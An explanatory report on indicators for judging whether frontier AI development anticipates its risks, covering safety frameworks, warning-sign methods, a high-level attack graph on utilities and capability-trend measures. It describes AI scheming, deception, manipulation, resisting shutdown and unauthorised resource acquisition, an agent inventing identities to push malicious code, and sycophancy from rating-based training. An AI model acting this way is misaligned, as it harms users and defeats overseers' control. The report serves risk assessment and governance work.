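# Indicators for judging whether AI development proceeds with adequate foresight

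## What it means to judge foresight in AI development

Foresight in AI development means anticipating the risks of AI systems and preparing for them before people start using the systems. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because their new abilities can create hazards that nobody has had to manage before. Governments, outside researchers and developers all have reasons to ask whether the preparation is adequate, but none of them can observe foresight directly. They have to infer what people knew, expected and had ready at a given moment from evidence such as dated forecasts, test results, published commitments and the decisions that followed. An *indicator* is a quantity or event that serves as evidence about something one cannot observe directly.

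Ten model releases without serious harm are weak evidence that a company foresaw the risks well, although judging by results would be simpler. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that each release by a careless developer has an independent 5% chance of causing serious harm, and each release by a careful one has a 0.5% chance. The careless developer would still complete ten releases without serious harm about 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for the careful one. Ten such releases would therefore raise the odds that a developer is careful by a factor of only 1.6. A longer record would be stronger evidence, but waiting for one risks harms severe enough to be unacceptable even once.

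Good preparation can also make a forecast look wrong. If a team foresees a harm and prevents it, anyone who scores only the prediction will mark it wrong. *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction* (Katzman, Dillahunt and Green, 2025) defines anticipation as foresight combined with action. Katzman and colleagues would therefore judge the process: how the team looked for possible harms, what it wrote down, and whether it acted on what it found.

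This seems mostly right, though a company can comply in form only, and Katzman and colleagues warn that such compliance can serve as cover. A standard that ignored accuracy altogether would also excuse bad forecasters. An observer can usually score forecasts of capability against what happened, but forecasts of harm need more care because safeguards can change the outcome. Safeguards may stop anyone from using a model to attack a hospital's computers, but they do much less to change when some model first has the skill to do so.

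### The basic terms

A *forecast* is a claim about the future, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a weather service's estimate that a river has a 30% chance of flooding a town this week. The water level at a gauge upstream is an example of an indicator. A *threshold* is a reading, fixed in advance, at which a stated response is due, say four metres on that gauge. The *response* is what people then do, such as closing the floodgates. *Lead time* is the time between the warning and the flood, and a warning is useful only if the lead time is longer than the response takes.

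A flood gauge is a *leading indicator* because its reading changes before the harm, while the number of flooded houses is a *lagging indicator* because it changes only afterward. The same reading can be either, depending on the event. For example, a high score on a hacking test comes before any attack someone carries out with the model, but after the training that gave the model the skill.

In AI development, much of this material appears in two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities to thresholds and required safeguards. A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published at release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most such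 measures remain voluntary.

### Why waiting for evidence is risky

Foresight matters partly because people often can't wait for a technology's problems to appear and then fix them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know about or foresee them and be able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his statement of what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when control is possible, people know too little about the social harms to justify it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

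Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but nobody could predict air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. By the time these effects were clear, the car was hard to change because many other technologies had developed around it and would have had to change too.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to try to predict better, and advised people to make "corrigible" decisions instead. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and can undo the damage at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) point out that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect his other remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and making experts less dogmatic. A system of many small units, for instance, is easier to change than one that depends on a few very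 large ones.

Croy reasonably objects that corrigibility costs money, and that someone who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring it. Without some ability to predict, people cannot decide how much to spend on corrigibility, or where. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car of 1990 was also new, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. Frontier AI is probably less predictable than the 1990 electric car and more predictable than the 1908 car. Developers already test for specific hazards such as help with biological weapons, yet, as Bengio and colleagues note, they cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. Indicators are useful in this middle ground because they can help people decide where to look and what to keep reversible, even when much of the future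 remains unknown.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an AI-specific version of the problem, the "evidence dilemma". Measures that policymakers take on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition adds that early action can entrench ineffective interventions.

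In Collingridge's case, nobody in 1908 had the missing knowledge, but AI companies already have some of the knowledge that policymakers lack. Bengio and colleagues trace the evidence dilemma partly to gaps in scientific understanding and partly to "information asymmetries", in which developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal tests, but leave much of this undisclosed. Policymakers can therefore sometimes obtain evidence from developers instead of waiting for it to emerge. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly recommends transparency and early risk assessment, with methods that engineers already use in nuclear safety and flight control but that AI developers have not widely adopted.

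Another approach is to sort the risks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. For each risk, it proposes either starting on mitigations now or deferring the risk until there is more evidence about the capabilities behind it. Deferring saves effort on worries that prove unfounded, but it is safe only if somebody is watching for those capabilities and could still act once they appear.

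Early warning systems are meant to make such deferral workable. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two designs. One triggers safeguards when new evidence of risk turns up, and the other requires the developer to provide evidence of safety before release. When there is no evidence either way, the developer carries on under the first design but has to stop under the second. Where tests are weak, the choice of design may matter more than the exact threshold.

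### How a frontier model comes into use

How much a warning can change depends on the model's stage of development. Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. In *pretraining*, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In *post-training*, developers refine the base model. They fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples, and use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they want and penalise the others.

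*Testing* overlaps with post-training because developers typically alternate between the two until the model meets their specifications. They also combine the model with filters, tools and an interface to make a usable system. *Internal deployment* is the developer's use of the model in its own work, often before any public release. *Release* gives outsiders access. The developer either provides access through its servers or lets anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt.

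| Stage | What a warning could still change |
|---|---|
| Before and during pretraining | Whether to train the model, how large to make it, which data to leave out |
| Post-training | Which skills to strengthen, which requests the model learns to refuse, whether to pause |
| Testing | Which safeguards to add, whether to test further, whether to let staff use the model |
| Internal deployment | What the model can reach inside the company, how closely people monitor it |
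| Release | Who gets access, when and in what form |
| After release | Filters and access, if the model runs on company servers; only outside defences, if the weights are public |

Developers have the most options at the stages in the early rows. Researchers have found, for example, that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. By the end of pretraining, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes dropping the model expensive. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. A single model can thus go through both halves of Collingridge's dilemma between training and release.

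Internal deployment is easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, and outsiders know little about them. A rule that requires safeguards only at release comes too late to prevent harm that a model could do inside the company before then.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 is a useful case. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber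 Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Here a threshold already existed, the warning came before release, and the company changed its training. But the warning came from tests of a model that already had much of the skill, too late to inform the decision to train Astra. The risk also began before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called for stronger safeguards across all stages of training and cited risks in developing and testing such models internally.

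A developer may also withdraw a promised response before it has to act on it. Anthropic, another frontier developer, had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Speed and foresight

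It is tempting to treat fast progress as reckless and slow progress as safe. The two properties can come apart. The *International AI Safety Report* put the growth in computing power for training leading models at about four times a year, and projected from this that some models would use about 100 times as much by the end of 2026 as the largest of 2023. That is extremely fast, and anyone with the trend line could see it coming. (What the extra computing power would enable models to do was much harder to say.)

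Slow progress can also lack foresight. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a set of case studies of past hazards. In many of them, adequate information about the hazard existed well before regulators took decisive action. Either the information did not reach the right decision-makers early enough or they discounted it, so more time would not obviously have helped.

*Informed progress* is development, at any speed, in which people forecast and measure the risks and match them with responses they agreed in advance. *Unchecked acceleration* is development that speeds up while those steps are missing, late or without effect on decisions. Speed still matters because faster development leaves less time to prepare. If a government needs a year to build a defence against a capability that arrives in six months, the defence will be late even if the forecast was accurate.

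### Five questions

The following questions are original to this report and are not an established test. Alternatives include the OECD's framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies.

1. **Did anyone name the hazard and forecast its arrival?** A general warning that AI may be dangerous gives nobody a date to prepare for. A useful forecast names the capability or harm, and says by when and how likely.
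2. **Would an indicator show it early?** The reading has to change while the decisions in the table above are still open. A count of victims will not do.
3. **Did the people responsible agree on a response in advance?** Someone has to have written down what happens at which reading, and the commitment must still be in force when the reading comes.
4. **Did the response come in time?** This covers both whether anyone acted and whether the action took effect before the harm could occur. A pause in training does little about a model that staff already use every day.
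5. **Could someone other than the developer check?** The developer holds most of the evidence and has a commercial interest in what it shows. If no outsider can inspect the tests or the decisions, the answers to the other four questions rest on the developer's word.

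## Choosing what to measure

Choosing an indicator starts with a particular outcome that someone fears. Expert rankings can help to pick that outcome. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the panel ranked weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities, centralisation of power and false information among the most important risks. But the experts also gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so the survey doesn't narrow the choice much. Whichever one a government or company picks, it still has to work out what would happen before that outcome.

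### Canaries

Coal miners used canaries as an early warning of bad air. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a three-step method for finding similar warning signs for AI.

The organisers first ask experts for milestones on the way to the feared event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know first-hand. A machine-learning researcher may have little idea what stands between today's systems and human-level AI, but she can describe what goes wrong with the methods she uses every day. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, so "the system forgets old tasks when it learns new ones" becomes "the system can keep learning without forgetting".

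Next, the experts connect the milestones in a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group can use a stricter rule and draw an arrow only where B is impossible without A. The experts can draw separate graphs and merge them, or draw one together and vote on the arrows they disagree about.

Finally, they look for two kinds of milestone to use as canaries. A hub has many outgoing arrows, so reaching it opens up many other milestones. A bottleneck is a milestone that developers must reach before some important later one.

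Cremer and Whittlestone sketch how this might work for election manipulation. The organisers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and ask what holds them back. Suppose the interviewees say that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills that a more convincing bot needs. If many of those skills depended on recognising emotion in text, emotion recognition would be the canary, or early warning sign, and regulators could follow research on it.

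A canary must still give enough lead time to be useful, so Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that future graphs include time estimates. They also acknowledge that a good map of milestones could help developers reach those milestones sooner.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies use a related method called "indications and warning". During the Cold War, US analysts listed in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving forces or building up equipment, and then looked for signs of it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies this method to loss of control. Loss of control here means that an AI system goes beyond its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

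In this method an indicator is a behaviour to watch for, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without authorisation
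- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an unintended goal that looked right in training
- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

They then grade the overall situation on a scale, which in condensed form runs as follows.

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
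| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections fail and the harm is large-scale |

The analogy with military warning is weaker than it looks. An army generally has to move its forces before it invades, and analysts can study past invasions. There is no past loss of control to study, and the seven behaviours came from working-group discussions and observed trends, so it is unclear which of them would have to occur before control is lost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that researchers have already observed all seven. Checking only whether each one occurs therefore gives no further warning. The useful measures are how often they occur, in which settings and in what combinations.

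The scale is hard to apply. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) assigns Level 2 to a group of incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents acted against real systems during tests. In one of them, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. The paper counts three indicators in that case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Three indicators in one case is also part of the description of Level 4. The incident qualifies for Level 4 if meeting one condition is enough, but falls well short if every condition is required, since there was no evidence of harm. The distinction between Levels 1 and 2 is also unclear here, because the incidents began in tests and reached real systems. Two careful readers could assign different levels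 from the same facts, which is a serious problem for a scale meant to guide action.

Timing is another difficulty, because the upper levels depend mostly on incidents, which are lagging indicators. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that the systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4.

A broader list comes from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), which took up catastrophic risks and ongoing harms as the ninth of its questions. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms* calls for warning signs and thresholds in these areas:

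- computing power
- demonstrations of dangerous AI abilities
- job loss
- lawsuits
- testimony from experts in diverse disciplines
- the spread of fake content, impersonations and cyberattacks

The aim is to notice dangers that build gradually. Computing power and demonstrated abilities are leading indicators, while job losses and lawsuits mostly lag. But a rise in small harms can warn of larger ones. The list includes effects on society that a test of a model would miss, but it gives no figures, so someone would still have to decide how many impersonations are too many.

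### Pairing risks with safeguards

A dangerous ability is less worrying if nobody can misuse it, so safeguards need to be measured as well as abilities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts two kinds of measurable indicator from established risk management. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* shows whether the safeguards work, such as the number of user conversations each month that get around the model's restrictions.

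An if-then rule links a model's ability to the safeguard it requires. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The developer must then maintain a specified level of security against theft of the model to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The rule combines the ability, the safeguard and the amount of risk people will accept, and fixing any two determines the third. Developers often leave out the safeguard. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no systematic mapping from capability thresholds to containment measures in one company's framework.

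Risk indicators can also track developments outside the company. Campos and colleagues suggest watching for greater use of language models in cybercrime, or for new tools that make an existing model more dangerous. A developer that looks only at its own test scores would miss both.

### An example: attacks on essential services

One feared outcome is that attackers use AI to shut down a water or power supply. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models this separately for small and large facilities. The attackers enter through the office network and cross from there to the systems that control the machinery. The graph below is a simplified illustration that no expert panel has vetted.

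```
Finding and exploiting       Deceiving staff
software flaws               by message
   |         |                    |
   |         v                    v
   |      Breaking into the office network
   |                 |
   |                 v
   +----> Crossing to the control systems
                     |
                     v
          Disabling the equipment <---- Knowledge of
                     |                  industrial machinery
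                     v
          Water or power supply fails
```

Finding software flaws is the hub, since it helps with both breaking in and crossing over. The three steps down the middle are all bottlenecks, and probabilities can help to choose between them. Murray and colleagues estimate each step's chance of success given success in the step before, and multiply the results. Suppose attackers break in 50% of the time, cross over in 10% of those cases, and then disable the equipment in 40% of the cases where they cross over. The whole attack succeeds 2% of the time. If AI made the break-in certain, that would rise to only 4%, whereas it would rise to 10% if AI instead raised the chance of crossing over to 50%.

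The best bottleneck to watch is usually the step at which attackers now fail most often, provided AI could plausibly help with it. Murray and colleagues don't ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because even perfect AI help with such a step would make the whole attack at most about 1.18 times as likely to succeed. To estimate expected yearly harm, they multiply the attack's probability of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack.

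Three indicators follow from the graph. The first is the share of real software flaws that a model can exploit in a common test. The second is how often the model gets from the office network to the control systems in a mock-up of a utility. The third, a control indicator, is how often outside testers get the model to help with an attack despite its safeguards. The ratings are rough judgements on five criteria.

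| Indicator | Lead time | Resistance to gaming | Comparability between developers | Public availability | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws | High | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Crossing a mock utility network | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Getting past safeguards | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High |

The flaw test gives the earliest warning because a model can acquire the skill long before anyone assembles a full attack. Anyone with access to the model can run a published test, but published tasks can end up in a model's training data. The mock network is harder to prepare for if the testers keep changing it, but they would probably keep the details private because a realistic plan of a utility is useful to attackers.

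The safeguard test comes last because the safeguards have to exist first. Its results depend heavily on the testers' skill and how long they try. The test is worth including because a developer can hold back a release until the safeguards improve. It would be of little use for a model whose weights are public, since users can modify the model to remove its restrictions.

The three indicators are more useful together because they have different weaknesses. Keeping only the one with the highest total rating would leave the watcher entirely dependent on the flaw test, which is the easiest to game.

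### How the choice goes wrong

People tend to measure what is easy to measure. Murray and colleagues searched 24 cybersecurity benchmarks for ones that were credible, relevant, consistently scored, rankable by difficulty and hard enough to leave room for improvement. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Several of the scenarios they studied begin with deceiving people, but neither benchmark directly tests that ability. They acknowledge this gap, and had to assume that hacking scores are also some indication of it. The benchmarks may not stay hard enough, since scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to about 60% between two Claude models released in 2025.

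The gap extends beyond cybersecurity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that real-time indicators of rapid capability gains are lacking, and calls for dashboards that cover more than computing power and benchmark scores. One suggestion is to track how widely organisations use autonomous agents in critical work. For essential services, that figure may matter as much as any test score, but someone would have to collect the data from thousands of utilities.

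*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a chatbot to earn high satisfaction ratings, and the chatbot learns to agree with everyone, including users who are dangerously wrong. The ratings were a fair guide to helpfulness until the developer started training the chatbot to raise them.

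Companies may have reasons to push a warning indicator up or down. A company that wants to impress customers has a reason to raise its model's hacking score, while one that must adopt costly safeguards at 60% has a reason to stay below that threshold. On a 40-task test, a model that passes 24 tasks reaches 60%, and failing one more would put it below. A company can lower the score without cheating by giving the model weaker tools or fewer attempts. Campos and colleagues therefore want testers to put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as an attacker would, and want independent third parties to vet the procedure.

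Hazards that nobody listed are harder to deal with. Cremer and Whittlestone's method requires someone to name the feared event at the start, and Murray and colleagues say that their models can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. Even the small graph above omits a possible route. Some utilities may have control equipment connected directly to the internet, and attackers who found it could bypass the office network.

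Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company look for dangers without a fixed list of categories. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. Risk analysts had been concerned with what a model learned about biological weapons in training, but these models could also become dangerous through material a user supplies afterward. Analysts should redraw the graph after a finding like that. Open-ended testing will still miss some dangers, but it makes someone responsible for looking for them.

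A sensitive indicator also raises false alarms. Suppose 5% of new models have some dangerous skill, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of the alarms would be real. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather spend slightly too much on monitoring false warning signs than miss a real one. This is reasonable when an alarm leads to a second, more careful test, but much less so when it stops a training run, since about two out of three stoppages would be unnecessary and people would soon learn to ignore the indicator.

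### Whether the graphs are more than opinion

Linking experts' opinions with arrows in a diagram does little to turn their numerical estimates into evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are no objective data linking benchmark scores to changes in real attacks. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the effects of AI for a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the test tasks got harder. They therefore agreed least about the more capable future models, which are the ones that foresight is about.

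A language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, including both attacks on infrastructure. In the one scenario where a comparison was possible, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were far higher than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as high.

The arrows are less of a problem because people can test some of them. If crossing a network depends on finding software flaws, a model that fails the flaw test should also fail to cross the mock utility's network. If it reliably crosses anyway, the arrow is wrong or incomplete. Passing both tests would be weaker evidence about the arrow, since newer models tend to improve at many things at once.

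Such a check needs a separate test for each milestone, as Cremer and Whittlestone's other illustration shows. They used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from average human performance on economically relevant tasks, and drew the arrows themselves. One of their three candidate canaries was "variable-binding", roughly the ability to build abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine. They guessed that it underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning, among other things. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematical problems. Either they have acquired variable-binding or the arrow was wrong, and it is hard to tell which without an agreed test for it.

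Cremer and Whittlestone reply that the realistic alternative is for policymakers to ignore the question or rely on individual scholars' guesses, which they expect to be wrong more often than a structured group's. That is plausible, but they haven't shown it, and they say the way to find out is to try the method and track its predictions. Until then, a graph seems good enough to justify monitoring a milestone, which takes little effort, but not to justify stopping a training run without further evidence.

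## Measuring how fast capabilities are growing

A milestone is a more useful warning if people also know roughly when models will reach it. If a water utility needs a year to protect its control systems, whether it should start now depends on how quickly models are getting better at crossing networks. One test result can't show that, so evaluators have to score models from different years on a single scale and work out the trend.

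Most *benchmarks* (fixed sets of test tasks) cover too short a stretch of progress to measure how fast capabilities are growing. Early models fail nearly all of a hard benchmark and later ones pass nearly all of it, and at either extreme, scores are a poor measure of how much models differ. METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and log-perplexity avoid this problem in different ways.

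### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which lets it combine easy and hard tests. As *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, the original study drew on three sets of tasks. One contains 66 small steps in software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. *The latest AI scaling graph* describes a longer task, in which a programmer must process payments across time zones and currencies without duplicating any. Human experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

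METR then gives the same tasks to a model, records how often it succeeds, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (log2 H − log2 T)))
```

Here T is the time the task takes a person, k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the *time horizon*. When T equals H, the chance of success is 50%. A hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a k of 0.6 would succeed at about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. If METR defined the horizon at 80% success instead of 50%, the same model's horizon would be 12 minutes.

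*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimates for several models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was only about one hour, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

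*Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that a chart based on it has no bearing on reliability. The objection is fair when judging whether a company can hand its work to a model. It has less force for some of the hazards in this report, because a tool that works half the time may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

The tasks are a bigger problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that mistakes in them rarely have consequences. He also thinks METR timed too few people and that they were not representative. Timing errors would affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every recorded human time were double the true one, every horizon would double too, but the growth rate would stay the same. The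 growth rate would be wrong if the error were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible.

There is some evidence that models do worse on ordinary work. METR's own *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At 80% success, the time horizon on real work there grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart implied. So the time horizon seems a reasonable guide to progress on well-specified software tasks, but it probably exaggerates how fast people can hand over messier tasks to AI.

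### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from 37 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the formula for a similar index built from mathematics questions:

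```
chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))
```

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the observed results at once. Models don't need to have taken the same tests if the tests overlap enough. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

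For a question with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. At abilities of 1, 2 and 3, the chance is 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal gains in ability raise the score by less and less as a model nears the top, so a plot of raw scores would show progress slowing down when it wasn't. The index avoids this as long as it includes some harder tests.

Epoch AI sets its capability scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In an early edition of the scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8, with an uncertainty interval from about 115 to 133. In a newer table, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.55 in March 2026. The record rose about 8.5 points in the seven months after GPT-5, a rate of roughly 15 points a year.

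The index's points have no meaning outside its formula, so a gain from 150 to 160 may not be as useful, or as dangerous, as one from 130 to 140. The score also depends on which benchmarks it includes, and Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from a different selection.

### Log-perplexity

A language model works through text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Log-perplexity*, also called pretraining loss, is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

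```
log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N
```

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0. Raising e to the power of 0.77 gives the *perplexity*, 2.15, so the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Testers use *held-out* text, which they have kept out of the training data, so that the model can't score well by memorising it.

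On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on it. The held-out text was OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model that scored 0.76.

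Developers can measure log-perplexity as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training turns the base model into a product, so it is available earlier than either of the other indicators. They also don't need new tasks to measure it as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in log-perplexity, though he acknowledges that nobody could predict which ability would appear at which value.

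Pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, which is its main weakness as a measure. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's "AI speed limit" initiative on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

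| Model | Log-perplexity | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical by log-perplexity but 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. The difference is that o1 and o3 are *reasoning models*, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Anyone who tracked only log-perplexity in 2024 and 2025 would have missed most of the progress.

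### Testing for acceleration

People are quick to see a bend in a chart. A curve with a bend will also nearly always fit past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more freedom to follow the points. A fairer test is which of the two better predicts data that was not used to fit either one.

In a made-up example, the scores from five successive half-years are 100, 102, 104, 106 and 110. The best-fitting straight line predicts 111.6 for the next half-year. A line that bends after the fourth score passes through all five and predicts 114. If the next score is 114, the bend was real, and the straight line misses by 2.4 points. If the next score is 110, back on the old trend of two points per half-year, the fifth score was a fluke. The bent line then misses by 4 points and the straight line by 1.6, even though the bent line fitted the past scores perfectly.

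In a study published in April 2026, Epoch AI systematically tested eight candidate curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against all later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months following the data used in each fit.

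They applied the test to four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means a constant doubling time and acceleration means the doubling time is getting shorter. A horizon that keeps doubling every seven months is growing exponentially but is not accelerating in this sense.

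Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. There was also only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

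The result is convincing about the past, at least for mathematics and programming. A computer can check answers in those subjects, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI cautions that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker support than it appears, because developers have worked hard on the kinds of task that dominate both.

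The study is less informative about the future. Several other curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of straight lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. A pair of straight lines implies a single change of speed, while a hyperbola implies continuing acceleration. Epoch AI also chose the candidate curves after reasoning models had appeared. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

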